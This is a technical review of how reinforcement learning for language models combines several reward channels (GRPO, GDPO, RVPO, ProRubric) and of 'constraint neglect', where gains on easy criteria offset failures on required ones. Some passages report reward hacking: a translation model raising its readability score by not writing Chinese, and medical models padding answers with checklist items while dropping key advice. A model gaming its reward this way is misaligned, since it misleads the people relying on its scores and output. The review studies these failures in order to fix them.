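# Constraint neglect in multi-objective reinforcement learning from human feedback, and whether penalising reward variance fixes it

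## How several rewards become one training signal

Reinforcement learning is the stage of a language model's training in which the model writes responses, some procedure scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers usually want several things from a response, such as a correct answer, the required format and no needless length. Each can have its own score, or *reward channel*, but the update needs a single number per response. *Aggregation* is the rule that produces this number. The common rule is to add or average the channels, which differ only by a constant factor. Under either, high scores on some channels can make up for a low score on another. *RVPO* (Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra, 2026), a paper from Apple, attributes to this a failure it calls *constraint neglect*, and proposes penalising responses whose scores are uneven. The proposal modifies a particular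 sequence of calculations, and most of the argument about it depends on what each step does.

### Where the scores come from

In the original form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses and pick the better one. Developers use these comparisons to train a *reward model*, a network that predicts which response people will prefer. They then train the language model (the *policy*) to earn a high predicted score, minus a penalty for drifting too far from a reference copy. The usual training algorithm was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) note in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* that this pipeline holds four models in memory at once, which is one reason people looked for methods that need fewer computing resources.

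The term "human feedback" now loosely covers scores that come from programs and language models. In mathematics and programming, a short program can compare the final answer with the known one or run a set of tests. For tasks with no checkable answer, developers often write a *rubric*, a checklist of criteria for one prompt, and have a second language model judge each item. Rubrics also help where a checkable answer exists, according to the review *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), because a correct final answer can rest on bad reasoning. The reward is usually a weighted sum of the criterion scores, as in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026). *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that a plain correctness check is then a rubric with one criterion of weight one.

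The average score can be fairly high even when many responses fail at least one criterion. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a small training run that used 402 prompts, with an average of 7.4 yes-or-no criteria each, and a Gemini model as judge. The mean rubric score rose from 0.774 in the first pass over the training data to 0.825 in the third. On 81 validation prompts, the number of responses with a perfect score rose from 21 to 30 at the best checkpoint, while the other 51 still failed at least one criterion.

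### GRPO, step by step

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the later methods build on. PPO needs an extra network, the value model, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops the value model and compares each response with other responses to the same prompt. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that this saves memory but requires more samples per prompt.

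1. Sample G responses to one prompt from the current policy. These form the *rollout group*. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question; Montero and colleagues used 4 or 16.
2. Score every response on every channel.
3. Add the channels, giving one total per response.
4. Subtract the group's mean total from each total.
5. Divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is the *advantage*, the number that sets how strongly training makes a response more or less likely.
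6. Update the policy, raising the probability of responses with positive advantages and lowering that of the others.

Writing $R_{j,g}$ for the reward of response $g$ on channel $j$, and $M$ for the number of channels, steps 3 to 5 are

$$S_g = \sum_{j=1}^{M} R_{j,g}, \qquad A_g = \frac{S_g - \mathrm{mean}(S_1,\dots,S_G)}{\mathrm{std}(S_1,\dots,S_G)}.$$

In the standard version, every token of a response receives the same advantage $A_g$. For each token, let $\rho$ be its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated the response. Training maximises the smaller of $\rho A_g$ and the same product with $\rho$ clipped to a narrow band around 1, which discourages large policy changes based on one batch of samples. A separate term penalises distance from the reference model.

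For example, a group might contain four responses, with correctness and format each scored 0 or 1. One response earns both points, one is correct but malformed, one is well-formed but wrong, and one earns nothing. The totals are 2, 1, 1 and 0, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.82 (dividing by G − 1), so the advantages are 1.22, 0, 0 and −1.22. The correct but malformed response and the well-formed but wrong one both get an advantage of zero, and the calculation treats them identically after step 3.

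### Wide channels dominate narrow ones

In that example both channels have the same scale. Real ones often don't, and a sum of raw scores then gives influence to whichever channel happens to vary most. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, worked out how much. For a very large group, the correlation between channel $i$ and the GRPO advantage is

$$\mathrm{Corr}(R_i, A) = \frac{\sigma_i^2 + \sum_{j \neq i}\mathrm{Cov}(R_i, R_j)}{\sigma\,\sigma_i},$$

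where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the channel and $\sigma$ that of the total. If the channels are uncorrelated, this reduces to $\sigma_i/\sigma$. Their toy case has two such channels, with standard deviations 1 and 5. The total then has a standard deviation of about 5.1, and the advantage correlates at 0.98 with the wide channel and at 0.20 with the narrow one. Importance appears nowhere in the formula, only spread.

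They also trained 3-billion-parameter models to translate, with one reward for accuracy (BLEURT, a learned metric) and one for readability. The Llama model, translating English into Chinese, raised its readability score by producing text that wasn't in Chinese. Non-Chinese output rose from 14.7% before training to 68.7% under GRPO, while the accuracy score fell from 0.69 to 0.62. Scaling the rewards to the same spread before adding them reduced non-Chinese output to 5.6% and raised the accuracy score to 0.71.

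The readability metric caused part of the problem by rewarding text in the wrong language. When Ichihara and colleagues added a heavy penalty for non-Chinese output, GRPO's rate of such output dropped to 1.2% and most of its disadvantage in overall quality disappeared. An automatic judge preferred its translations to the untrained model's 71.5% of the time, against 74.0% for the rescaled version. The trial therefore shows that scale dominance makes a loophole much more harmful, but not that GRPO fails whenever two channels differ in spread. In another check, on translation into Japanese, they fixed each channel's mean and standard deviation in advance from older data, and this worked almost as well. The benefit seems to come from using a sensible scale rather than from recomputing it for each group.

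The same imbalance affects the denominator of the GRPO formula. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, start from the identity that the variance of a sum equals the sum of all the pairwise covariances. In their worked example, with four responses and three channels, the largest channel's variance is 14.17 out of a total of 15.55, or 91%, so the other two channels hardly affect the normalisation even though they are almost perfectly correlated with each other. This problem is milder than the one in the numerator because all responses in a group share one denominator, so it can change only the size of the update from that prompt, not the order of the responses. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) treats the division as an adaptive step size.

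### Different rewards, identical advantages

Summing rewards causes another problem even when they share the same scale. NVIDIA's *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two responses per prompt and two rewards, each worth 0 or 1. Each response's total is 0, 1 or 2, so there are six possible pairs of totals, ignoring order. GRPO reduces these to two outcomes. The pairs (0,1), (0,2) and (1,2) all give advantages of −0.71 and 0.71, while (0,0), (1,1) and (2,2) all give zeros. When the other response fails both requirements, a response that satisfies both therefore gets the same advantage as a response that satisfies just one of them.

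Adding the rewards and dividing by the standard deviation of the total each lose information. The sum doesn't show which channel the points came from. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captioning, states more generally that every combination of rewards with the same weighted total receives the same GRPO advantage, if the rest of the group stays the same. Dividing by the standard deviation then erases the size of the gap between totals, so totals of 0 and 1 give the same advantages as totals of 0 and 2. With two responses, this happens whatever the rewards.

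Skipping the division restores the erased gap, since the pairs (0,1) and (0,2) then become (−0.5, 0.5) and (−1, 1). Liu and colleagues tried this on a tool-calling task, in which the model must write structured requests to outside software. Over five runs, the version without division averaged 29.3% accuracy and 0% correct format, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for ordinary GRPO. The correctness reward ranges from −3 to 3 and the format reward from 0 to 1, so this may well be scale dominance again, though the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

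### GDPO: standardise first, then add

The method that Liu and colleagues propose, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), swaps the order of operations. It subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation within each channel, and only afterwards adds:

$$Z_{j,g} = \frac{R_{j,g} - \mathrm{mean}(R_{j,1},\dots,R_{j,G})}{\mathrm{std}(R_{j,1},\dots,R_{j,G})}, \qquad A_g = \sum_{j=1}^{M} w_j Z_{j,g}.$$

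$Z_{j,g}$ is the *standardised reward*, and $w_j$ is an optional weight, equal to 1 unless the developer chooses otherwise. A last step normalises over the whole batch, meaning all responses to all the prompts in one training step:

$$\hat{A}_g = \frac{A_g - \mathrm{mean}_{\text{batch}}(A)}{\mathrm{std}_{\text{batch}}(A) + \epsilon},$$

with $\epsilon$ a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Each channel's standardised rewards sum to zero within a group, so the batch mean is already zero and the step amounts to dividing everything by one number. It keeps the advantages from growing as the developer adds channels. Without it, Liu and colleagues found, training occasionally failed to converge. Ichihara and colleagues had published the same per-channel standardisation some months earlier, without the batch step.

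In the two-response example, (0,1) still gives −0.71 and 0.71, but (0,2) now gives −1.41 and 1.41, because the better response scores higher on both channels and the two advantages add up. GDPO therefore has three distinct outcomes where GRPO has two, and the difference grows with more responses or more channels. This count measures only how finely each method separates reward combinations. It doesn't show whether a developer cares about the extra distinctions, and only training runs can show whether they help.

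A standardised reward is relative to the group, so a score of zero means that a response is average for this prompt, not that it is acceptable. If all responses score the same on a channel, the channel contributes nothing, even when all of them fail it. Standardising also removes the scale of the raw reward. Multiplying the correctness reward by ten has no effect on $Z$, so a developer who had made correctness count more by giving it a larger range must use $w_j$ instead. For a pass-or-fail channel, the gap in $Z$ between passing and failing depends on the pass rate instead of the range. If a fraction $p$ of the group passes, the gap is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, using the version of the standard deviation that divides by $G$. The gap is 2 when half the group passes and about 4.1 when one response in sixteen does.

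### How much GDPO improves on GRPO

Liu and colleagues compared the two methods on tool calling, mathematics and programming, using open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. For tool calling, they trained Qwen2.5 models for 100 steps with four responses per prompt, and averaged the results of five runs. For mathematics, they used 500 steps and sixteen responses per prompt, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. The table shows their results on BFCL-v3, a tool-calling benchmark, and AIME, an American mathematics competition that was one of their five mathematics tests.

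| Model and test | Measure (%) | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, tool calling | accuracy | 17.9 | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| | correct format | 4.7 | 76.3 | 80.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, tool calling | accuracy | 31.9 | 39.2 | 40.9 |
| | correct format | 58.4 | 81.6 | 82.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, AIME | accuracy | 29.8 | 23.1 | 29.4 |
| | over the length limit | 91.5 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
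| DeepSeek-R1-7B, AIME | accuracy | 55.4 | 50.2 | 53.1 |
| | over the length limit | 85.6 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME | accuracy | 63.7 | 54.6 | 56.9 |
| | over the length limit | 71.3 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

The tool-calling gains are modest but were measured over repeated runs. The difference in range between the two rewards cannot fully explain the 0% correct format when the division was dropped, because ordinary GRPO reached 76.3% with the same difference.

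On AIME, GDPO was more accurate than GRPO for every model, by up to 6.3 points (6.7 in one passage of the paper). All three models were still less accurate after GDPO training than before it. The length limit presumably explains much of this loss, since the untrained models exceeded it in most AIME responses. Across five mathematics tests and three models, GDPO exceeded the limit less often than GRPO in all fifteen comparisons. Its accuracy was higher in ten, lower in four and equal in one.

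Standardising did not prevent an early drop in correctness in the 1.5B model. Under both methods, correctness fell while the length reward, which is the easier one, reached its ceiling within about 100 steps. GDPO then recovered the lost correctness and kept improving, but GRPO's correctness started to decline again after about 400 steps. In the 7B model, cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of over-long AIME responses by at most 1.3 points, and only a cut to 0.25 had a clear effect. Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better.

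On programming tasks, Liu and colleagues trained the 7B model with rewards for test results and length, then added a third for code that runs without errors. With two rewards, GDPO's pass rate was 1.1 to 3.3 points higher on all four benchmarks. With three, the pass rates were nearly equal, but GDPO produced fewer over-long responses and fewer bugs.

Outside comparisons are less favourable to GDPO. Hu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder models on a weighted sum of seven rewards and averaged the pass rates on four programming benchmarks. GDPO and GRPO scored about the same at 0.5 billion parameters (25.95% and 25.96%), 1.5 billion (35.40% and 35.59%) and 3 billion (43.41% and 43.29%). GDPO led only at 7 billion, with 48.88% against 47.28%. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practitioners' run logs, records four GDPO variants, none of which beat a baseline that counted the auxiliary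 rewards only when the answer was correct. This evidence is thin, since one variant was unstable and another ran out of memory. But the explanation in the logs, that standardising five channels diluted the correctness signal, is consistent with a second theorem by Ichihara and colleagues. Under that theorem, each of five uncorrelated channels has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{5}$, about 0.45, with the advantage, even if one channel matters much more than the others.

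### The channels are still added

In the four-response group from earlier, half the responses pass each channel, so the standardised rewards are 0.87 for a pass and −0.87 for a failure. The GDPO sums are 1.73, 0, 0 and −1.73. The correct but badly formatted response and the wrong but well-formatted one tie at zero, as they did under GRPO.

GDPO gives advantages of zero in an example where Liu and colleagues say it would give non-zero ones. Three responses score 1, 1 and 0 on one channel and 0, 0 and 1 on the other, so every total is 1 and GRPO's advantages are all zero. GDPO standardises each channel first, which gives 0.58, 0.58 and −1.15 on the first channel and the same numbers with opposite signs on the second. These cancel when GDPO adds them. With two equally weighted channels, this happens whenever all the totals in a group are equal, because one channel is then a constant minus the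 other. Unequal weights prevent the cancellation, and adding a third channel can too.

Ichihara and colleagues saw this stand-off in practice when they trained a Qwen model on general instructions with two rewards, one from a reward model that tends to favour long answers and one for matching a reference length. With GRPO, the first score rose from 5.55 to 5.81 while the second fell from 0.42 to 0.36. With standardised channels, the model finished at 5.51 and 0.44, almost where it had started. They regard this as the right outcome when two rewards conflict and both matter, but a developer who had hoped for progress on either might disagree.

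Montero and colleagues write the GDPO advantage as the mean of the standardised rewards, and they object to the mean because it lets a high score cancel a low one. If a response's format score is two standard deviations below the group's average and its length score is two above, its advantage is zero, the same as for a response that is average on both. They keep the standardised rewards but replace the mean with a soft minimum, which gives the lower scores more weight.

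## What constraint neglect is, and when averaging produces it

Montero and colleagues use "constraint neglect" to mean both that a high score on one channel offsets a failure on another, which hides the failure in the average, and that a model keeps improving on the easy channels during training while still failing a strict one. The offsetting follows from arithmetic, but we need experiments to find out whether it produces the training pattern. This report therefore calls the offsetting *compensation* and uses *constraint neglect* only for a policy's persistent failure on a required channel because the aggregation lets other channels compensate for it.

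A failure counts as constraint neglect only if it persists, since nearly every model fails something early in training, and only if the designer requires the channel. The aggregation must also be the cause, meaning that the same model, trained for as long on the same channels, would have failed less often under a rule that allowed less compensation. A low score alone can't establish this. When Montero and colleagues used GDPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model on medical questions, the model scored more than three times as high on communication quality as on completeness in HealthBench, a benchmark of health-related conversations. That gap could come from neglect or from a harder completeness test.

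### Two responses with the same mean

Suppose response A has a standardised reward of +1 for correctness and −1 for format, while response B has 0 for both. Their means are

$$\frac{1+(-1)}{2}=0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0+0}{2}=0,$$

so GDPO gives them the same advantage, and training makes neither more likely. Montero and colleagues describe a response like B as safely balanced. But zeros only make B average, so if most of the group has broken formatting, B probably does too. The example also needs graded channels. On a pass-or-fail channel with mixed results, every pass lies above the group's mean and every failure below it, so no response scores exactly zero.

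With weights, a high score on one objective can still offset a failure on another, but the amount needed changes. If format counts three times as much as correctness, A's weighted mean falls to −0.5 and B beats it, but a response with +3 for correctness and −1 for format now ties with B. The official rubric weights in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) are 3 for hard criteria and 1 for soft ones, so in a weighted total, meeting three soft criteria makes up for missing one hard criterion.

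Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, had already described the problem using two responses with the same total score, one helpful but dangerously harmful and the other acceptable on both counts. They point out that in a linear sum, several slightly good scores can offset one terrible score, and a gain in a score that is already good enough counts as much as an equal gain in one that is far too low.

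To test a remedy, they trained Gemma 2B, a small Google model, on the sum of a helpfulness reward and a reshaped harmlessness reward. The reshaping doubled harmlessness scores below zero and compressed those above zero with a logarithm. Excluding ties, an automatic judge chose this model over one trained on the plain sum in 75% of harmlessness comparisons and 52% of helpfulness comparisons. Part of the gain may come from counting harm more heavily, because the plain sum weighted both rewards equally.

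### Problems that resemble it

Constraint neglect is easy to confuse with scale dominance, where the channel with the widest range controls the total. Montero and colleagues blur the two in their introduction, where they describe the model as exploiting "high-variance metrics" to mask failures on low-variance ones. That description no longer fits after GDPO standardises the channels, because every active channel then has the same variance. A and B tie even though their channels have identical scales.

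Reward hacking, in the narrow sense, exploits a faulty score. For example, the translation model raised its readability score by not writing Chinese, because the metric rewarded text in the wrong language. Constraint neglect can happen even when every channel is accurate. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) uses "reward hacking" more broadly, to include a policy learning to recover the reward for a missed critical criterion by satisfying easier ones. This is reasonable if "the reward" means the final total, which is a poor measure of what the designer wanted. But the two problems need different repairs, because perfect judges would eliminate hacking in the narrow sense but not neglect that comes from adding the scores together.

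A channel's score can also stay low because its rewards give training no signal. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) lists as its first design requirement for GRPO that rewards should vary whenever responses differ in quality. If every response in a group fails a criterion, the update contains no information about how to pass it. This happens often with hard criteria. If a model passes a criterion 1% of the time, a group of sixteen responses contains at least one pass only about 15% of the time, and a group of four only about 4%. The final score may look like neglect, but changing the aggregation can't help when there are no passes to learn from, though more samples, partial credit or easier prompts might.

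Finally, the designer may want gains on one objective to compensate for losses on another. For example, a developer who rewards both brevity and detail may want somewhat long answers if they are full of useful detail.

### How adding the channels could cause neglect

Montero and colleagues never set out their causal argument step by step, but it seems to be this:

1. A sum gives the same credit for a point whichever channel it comes from.
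2. Points are harder to gain on some channels than on others.
3. Training is limited, or the channels conflict, so the model can't gain every point.
4. Training therefore improves the easy channels and leaves the hard ones failing.

The equal credit is a matter of algebra. In *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026), a missing required element lowers the total by exactly its weighted contribution, whatever the other scores are. *CompoWorld* (2026) follows this into the GRPO update. At the start of an update, before clipping takes effect, the part of the gradient that comes from the rewards is

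$$\frac{1}{\sigma_R+\delta}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\alpha_j\, g_j,$$

where $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation of the total reward in the group and $\delta$ a tiny constant. The vector $g_j$ is the signal from criterion $j$: the direction in which to change the model so that responses passing the criterion become more likely. A plain average gives every criterion the same coefficient, $\alpha_j = 1/M$.

Equal coefficients don't guarantee equal influence, because $g_j$ vanishes when all responses pass. *MetaRubric* (2026) objects that, under fixed weights, criteria the model has mastered keep their share of the reward while the missed ones gain no emphasis. That is true of the reward, but a fully mastered criterion no longer competes with the others in the update. Under GDPO, at least, a nearly mastered criterion keeps its full influence until the last failure disappears. If fifteen of sixteen responses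 pass, for example, the one that fails gets a standardised reward of about −3.9.

Criteria clearly differ in difficulty. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) sorts medical and science criteria into four bands each by how often the model failed them before training, from under 25% to over 75%. One version of its method, which borrows a statistical model of test questions, beat plain GRPO by 2.8 to 5.6 points in every band except one of the two easiest. Plain GRPO therefore appears to have missed possible gains at almost every level of difficulty. If it had neglected only the hard criteria, we would expect the improvement to be more concentrated in the hard bands.

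### A mean still rewards repair

The weak point of the argument is that adding the channels never removes the reward for fixing a failure. If A's format score rises from −1 to 0 and its correctness stays the same, its mean rises from 0 to 0.5. The increase would be 0.5 whatever the correctness score was.

If each channel has a maximum of 1, the average of the raw scores is 1 only when every channel is at its maximum. So if some response satisfies all the requirements, a policy that fully maximises the average will satisfy them all. A hard minimum, which counts only the lowest channel, has the same optimum. When such a response exists, averaging can delay success on the hard channel but can't prevent it. The NVIDIA length experiment looks a bit like this, since correctness recovered under GDPO after its early drop.

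Limited training alone doesn't explain constraint neglect well. If the model can improve on an easy reward channel and a hard one through separate changes, summing the rewards reinforces both changes at once. The hard channel may still improve slowly, but because successes are rare, not because gains on one channel compensate for losses on another. Compensation matters when success on the hard channel comes with losses on other channels.

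For example, suppose only one of sixteen responses passes a required format check, which gives it a standardised reward of about +3.9. If it scores −0.5 on each of nine other channels, its sum is about −0.6, and training makes the only well-formatted response less likely. When the other scores are unrelated to format, these cases roughly even out over many groups and mainly add noise, but if the scores tend to be low whenever the format is right, training keeps pushing against correct format. This can happen even if correct format and high scores on the other channels are compatible in principle, as long as they conflict among the responses the model currently produces.

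The reply fails completely when the aims are incompatible. For example, a reward might add a score for meeting a strict word limit to two graded channels, coverage and detail. An answer over the limit might score 1 for coverage, 1 for detail and 0 for length, a total of 2. The best answer within the limit might score 0.4, 0.4 and 1, a total of 1.8. Breaking the limit earns the higher total, so further training will only make the model break it more reliably. If coverage were the only other channel, the totals would be 1 and 1.4, and keeping to the limit would score higher. Splitting one aim into several criteria therefore changes the trade-off between aims, even if the weights stay the same.

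The penalty for moving away from the reference model also limits the objection, and it does so even when training is unlimited and the aims are compatible. Take the plain objective of expected reward minus $\lambda$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure of that distance. Its best policy has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\lambda}.$$

That is, the best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each response $y$ by a factor that grows with the response's reward. For example, if $\lambda$ is about 0.33, each point of reward multiplies the relative probability by 20. Suppose also that the reference model passes an easy requirement 50% of the time and a hard one 1% of the time, independently, and that passing each earns one point.

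A model that perfectly optimises the sum passes the easy requirement 95% of the time and the hard one only 17%. If the same two points go only to responses that pass both, the pass rate rises to 67% on the hard requirement and falls to 83% on the easy one. Much of the failure under the sum therefore comes from giving credit to responses that pass only the easy requirement. But the strength of the penalty also matters a great deal, since halving $\lambda$ raises the pass rate on the hard requirement from 17% to 80% under the same sum. These figures don't carry over to GRPO or GDPO, which rescale the rewards in each group.

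So the objection holds when one response can satisfy every channel, the model sometimes produces such responses, training continues long enough, and the penalty for drift is weak. Averaging can cause lasting neglect when the channels conflict, or when the drift penalty outweighs the reward from improving the hard channel. The algebra doesn't show how often real training runs meet either condition.

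### Preferences and constraints

Whether a persistent failure is a fault depends on whether the channel represents a preference or a constraint. In *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014) say that a policy that breaks a constraint, however well it does on other objectives, is worse than every policy that meets all the constraints. Doing well enough on other objectives can make up for a shortfall on a preference.

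Someone who asks how photosynthesis works may want a short answer and also want an example. They would probably accept thirty extra words for a good example, so length is a preference here, and a weighted sum describes it reasonably well. But if the outside software can't read a tool call, the call does nothing, and choosing a better tool doesn't make up for that. Valid format is therefore a constraint for tool calls, although the same format score might express only a preference in ordinary conversation. The training algorithm can't determine from the score alone whether format is a constraint or a preference.

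Raising a preference's weight may not be enough to turn it into a constraint. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) models an agent that chooses between an action favoured by its task and one favoured by a rule of conduct, using fixed weights on how much is at stake for each. If the weights are finite, the agent always has some probability of taking either action, so its policy never rules one out. This is partly due to the model's probabilistic choice rule, since an agent that always took the higher-scoring action would rule out the other in any given situation.

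When scores are bounded, a finite weight can make a channel behave like a constraint when ranking responses. If ten soft criteria are worth one point each, a required criterion worth eleven points outranks all of them together. A weight of 3 is enough only if there are no more than two soft criteria. GDPO can require a larger weight because, in groups of sixteen, the gap between passing and failing can be twice as wide on a soft criterion as on the required one. In the worst case, the required criterion needs a weight of about 21 to outrank ten soft criteria.

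Using weights this large deliberately introduces scale dominance. Under GRPO, differences on the required criterion will outweigh differences on the other ten for as long as some responses pass it and others fail. The weights also guarantee only how two responses are ranked, not how often the trained model will comply.

Finding a good weight by trial is also awkward. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual practice of adjusting the reward, training, looking at the behaviour and adjusting again as "a semi-blind manual process". Doubling the reward for an outcome doesn't necessarily double the outcome, and moderate cuts to the weight on length had little effect in the NVIDIA experiments.

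### Trade-offs that a weighted sum can't reach

Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning, which studies agents with several separate rewards, identified the limits of weighted sums long before anyone applied GRPO to rubrics. Roijers and colleagues illustrate these limits with a mining company choosing among three sites. Two sites each yield a different mineral, and the third yields some of both. The owner may prefer the mixed site because it serves both groups of customers, but if its total yield is low enough, no set of prices makes it the best choice.

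Another example in the survey has numbers. Three actions give rewards of (3,0), (0,3) and (1,1) on two objectives. With weight $w$ on the first objective and $1-w$ on the second, the weighted sums are

$$3w,\qquad 3(1-w),\qquad 1.$$

Whatever the value of $w$, one of the first two sums is at least 1.5, so the balanced action never wins. But each of the other actions is worse than (1,1) on one objective, so (1,1) is on the *Pareto front*, the set of options for which no alternative is better on one objective and at least as good on the rest. It isn't on the *convex hull*, the set of options that win for some choice of weights. This difficulty affects only some compromises. A balanced action worth (2,2) would be on both the Pareto front and the convex hull, and equal weights would select it.

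An agent that flips a fair coin between the first two actions earns (1.5, 1.5) on average, which beats (1, 1) on both objectives. Roijers and colleagues explain that when such mixtures are acceptable and only average rewards matter, mixing policies from the convex hull can match or beat every policy on the Pareto front. But maximising the weighted sum still can't single out the fair coin flip. With equal weights, both actions and every mixture of them score 1.5, and with any other weights, one of the two actions alone scores highest.

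An explicit constraint can allow a mixture of actions while ruling out each action by itself. If the agent must average at least 1 on both objectives, neither (3,0) nor (0,3) is allowed alone, but a coin flip between them is. *Multi-Objective Causal Bandits* (2026) makes the general point that some single action is always optimal for an unconstrained weighted sum, but constraints on average reward require evaluating the whole distribution over actions.

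Whether to constrain the average depends on who bears the result. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a commuter. If the employer is flexible, early days can make up for late ones, so it makes sense to average the outcomes and then evaluate the average. If the employer fines every late arrival, the commuter should evaluate each journey and then average the evaluations. The two procedures lead to the same policy when the utility function is linear, but they can differ sharply when it is nonlinear. For example, if utility is the smaller of the two rewards, the coin flip's average outcome of (1.5, 1.5) is worth 1.5. But each single outcome is (3,0) or (0,3), worth 0, while the balanced action is worth 1 every time.

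Language models sample their responses at random, and a user usually sees one response at a time. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct but in a broken format, and the other half are perfectly formatted but wrong. Its average scores for correctness and format are respectable, but it never gives a fully usable answer. Roijers and colleagues make a related objection to choosing a patient's treatment by coin flip, and Hayes and colleagues make one to a reservoir policy that has some chance of opening the dam gates and flooding a town.

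*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Tote Allocation in Human-Robot Collaborative Fulfillment Centers* (2026) reports the same problem with warehouse robots. A mixture of policies could come close to meeting the constraints on average while the individual policies violated different ones. The paper calls this "error cancellation" and prevents it by counting only violations, so that doing better than required on one constraint can't offset a violation of another.

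Training can still use a single number. A commenter on *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, an essay by Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert, pointed out that combining several values with a nonlinear function is still ordinary single-objective learning with a more complicated objective. The limits above apply to linear functions, and there are many nonlinear ones to choose from. Roijers and colleagues mention one principle for choosing, from earlier work on fairness between objectives, which is that making two objectives more equal should raise the value if the total stays the same. They call this a strong assumption that often won't apply. Where it does, it breaks the tie between A and B in favour of B.

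## Experiments on whether averaging causes the neglect

Two studies from September 2026 trained the same model under different aggregation rules to test whether adding the reward channels causes neglect. One trained small models to answer medical questions graded against long checklists, and the other trained them on mathematics with three simple rewards. In both, a weighted sum of the rewards did damage and combining them another way undid part of it, but the cause is less clear than either study claims.

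### Higher coverage, worse medical answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports experiments with Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. Each medical prompt came with a checklist, typically of 20 to 30 criteria. A language model, Doubao-mini, judged whether each response met each criterion, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. The researchers trained the models with GRPO for 300 steps, with eight responses per prompt and no penalty for drifting from the reference model.

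They then scored the models on HealthBench in two ways. *Coverage* is the score on criteria written for each particular question, the same kind of checklist used in training. *Appropriateness* is the score on a separate set of criteria, written by practising clinicians and held out of training. These criteria test whether the answer gets the decision right for the user, for example whether it states an emergency referral clearly instead of leaving it hard to find. Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, judged both.

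With the weighted sum, the 4B model's coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while its appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0 (averages of three runs). The 8B model's appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. When the researchers repeated the 4B runs and tracked 300 prompts, appropriateness dropped from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps and reached 23.8 by step 300, so more training seems unlikely to fix the problem.

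The answers also became four times as long. One trained model's reply to "My baby has a fever" ran to 10,890 characters and failed both of the clinicians' criteria. Judge models given no checklist also tended to prefer the untrained model's answers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred them in 66% of the pairs it could decide, and GPT-5.6-luna in 94%.

Appropriateness was never a reward channel, so its fall isn't in itself constraint neglect. But the study attributes the fall to compensation among the items on the training checklist.

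### What the reward paid for before training

The researchers tested part of this explanation without training anything. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases in several ways and recorded how the reward changed. The table gives the average change in points out of 100. The middle column shows results when the criteria are grouped but not reworded, and the last column shows results for ProRubric, the study's own method.

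| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Grouped, same wording | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a checklist item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

When scores were summed, an answer could drop its key advice, mention one more item, and score about six points higher. This is a direct form of compensation, and the summed score gave the model an incentive to learn it.

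Grouping the criteria removed the reward for naming things, but it didn't increase the penalty for omitting the key advice. Deleting that advice lowered the score by 0.9 points when the criteria were summed and by 0.8 when they were grouped. This is probably because the untrained model already failed most groups, and an omission can't lower the score of a group that has already failed.

### Regrouping the criteria

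ProRubric divides a checklist into two to five *dimensions*, such as recognising an emergency or planning the tests. A dimension earns credit only if the answer meets all of its criteria. Let $q_i$ be 1 if the answer complies with criterion $i$ and 0 otherwise, let $w_i$ be the criterion's weight, and let $D_k$ be the set of criteria in dimension $k$. The dimension's weight, $W_k$, is the sum of its criteria's weights, ignoring minus signs, and $W$ is the total weight of all the dimensions. The reward is then

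$$\frac{1}{W}\sum_k W_k\prod_{i\in D_k}q_i .$$

The product is 1 only when every $q_i$ is 1. If the criteria pass independently with probabilities $p_i$, the expected reward rises with $p_i$ at the rate

$$\frac{W_k}{W}\prod_{j\in D_k,\,j\neq i}p_j .$$

So the reward for meeting a criterion is proportional to the chance that all the other criteria in its dimension are met. In a dimension of seven equally weighted criteria, a plain sum gives each one 14% of the dimension's weight. Under ProRubric, the seventh is worth 26% of that weight if the other six each pass 80% of the time, but only 1.6% if they each pass half the time. Grouping therefore strengthens the incentive to finish a nearly complete dimension and almost removes the incentive to start on one that is unlikely to be completed.

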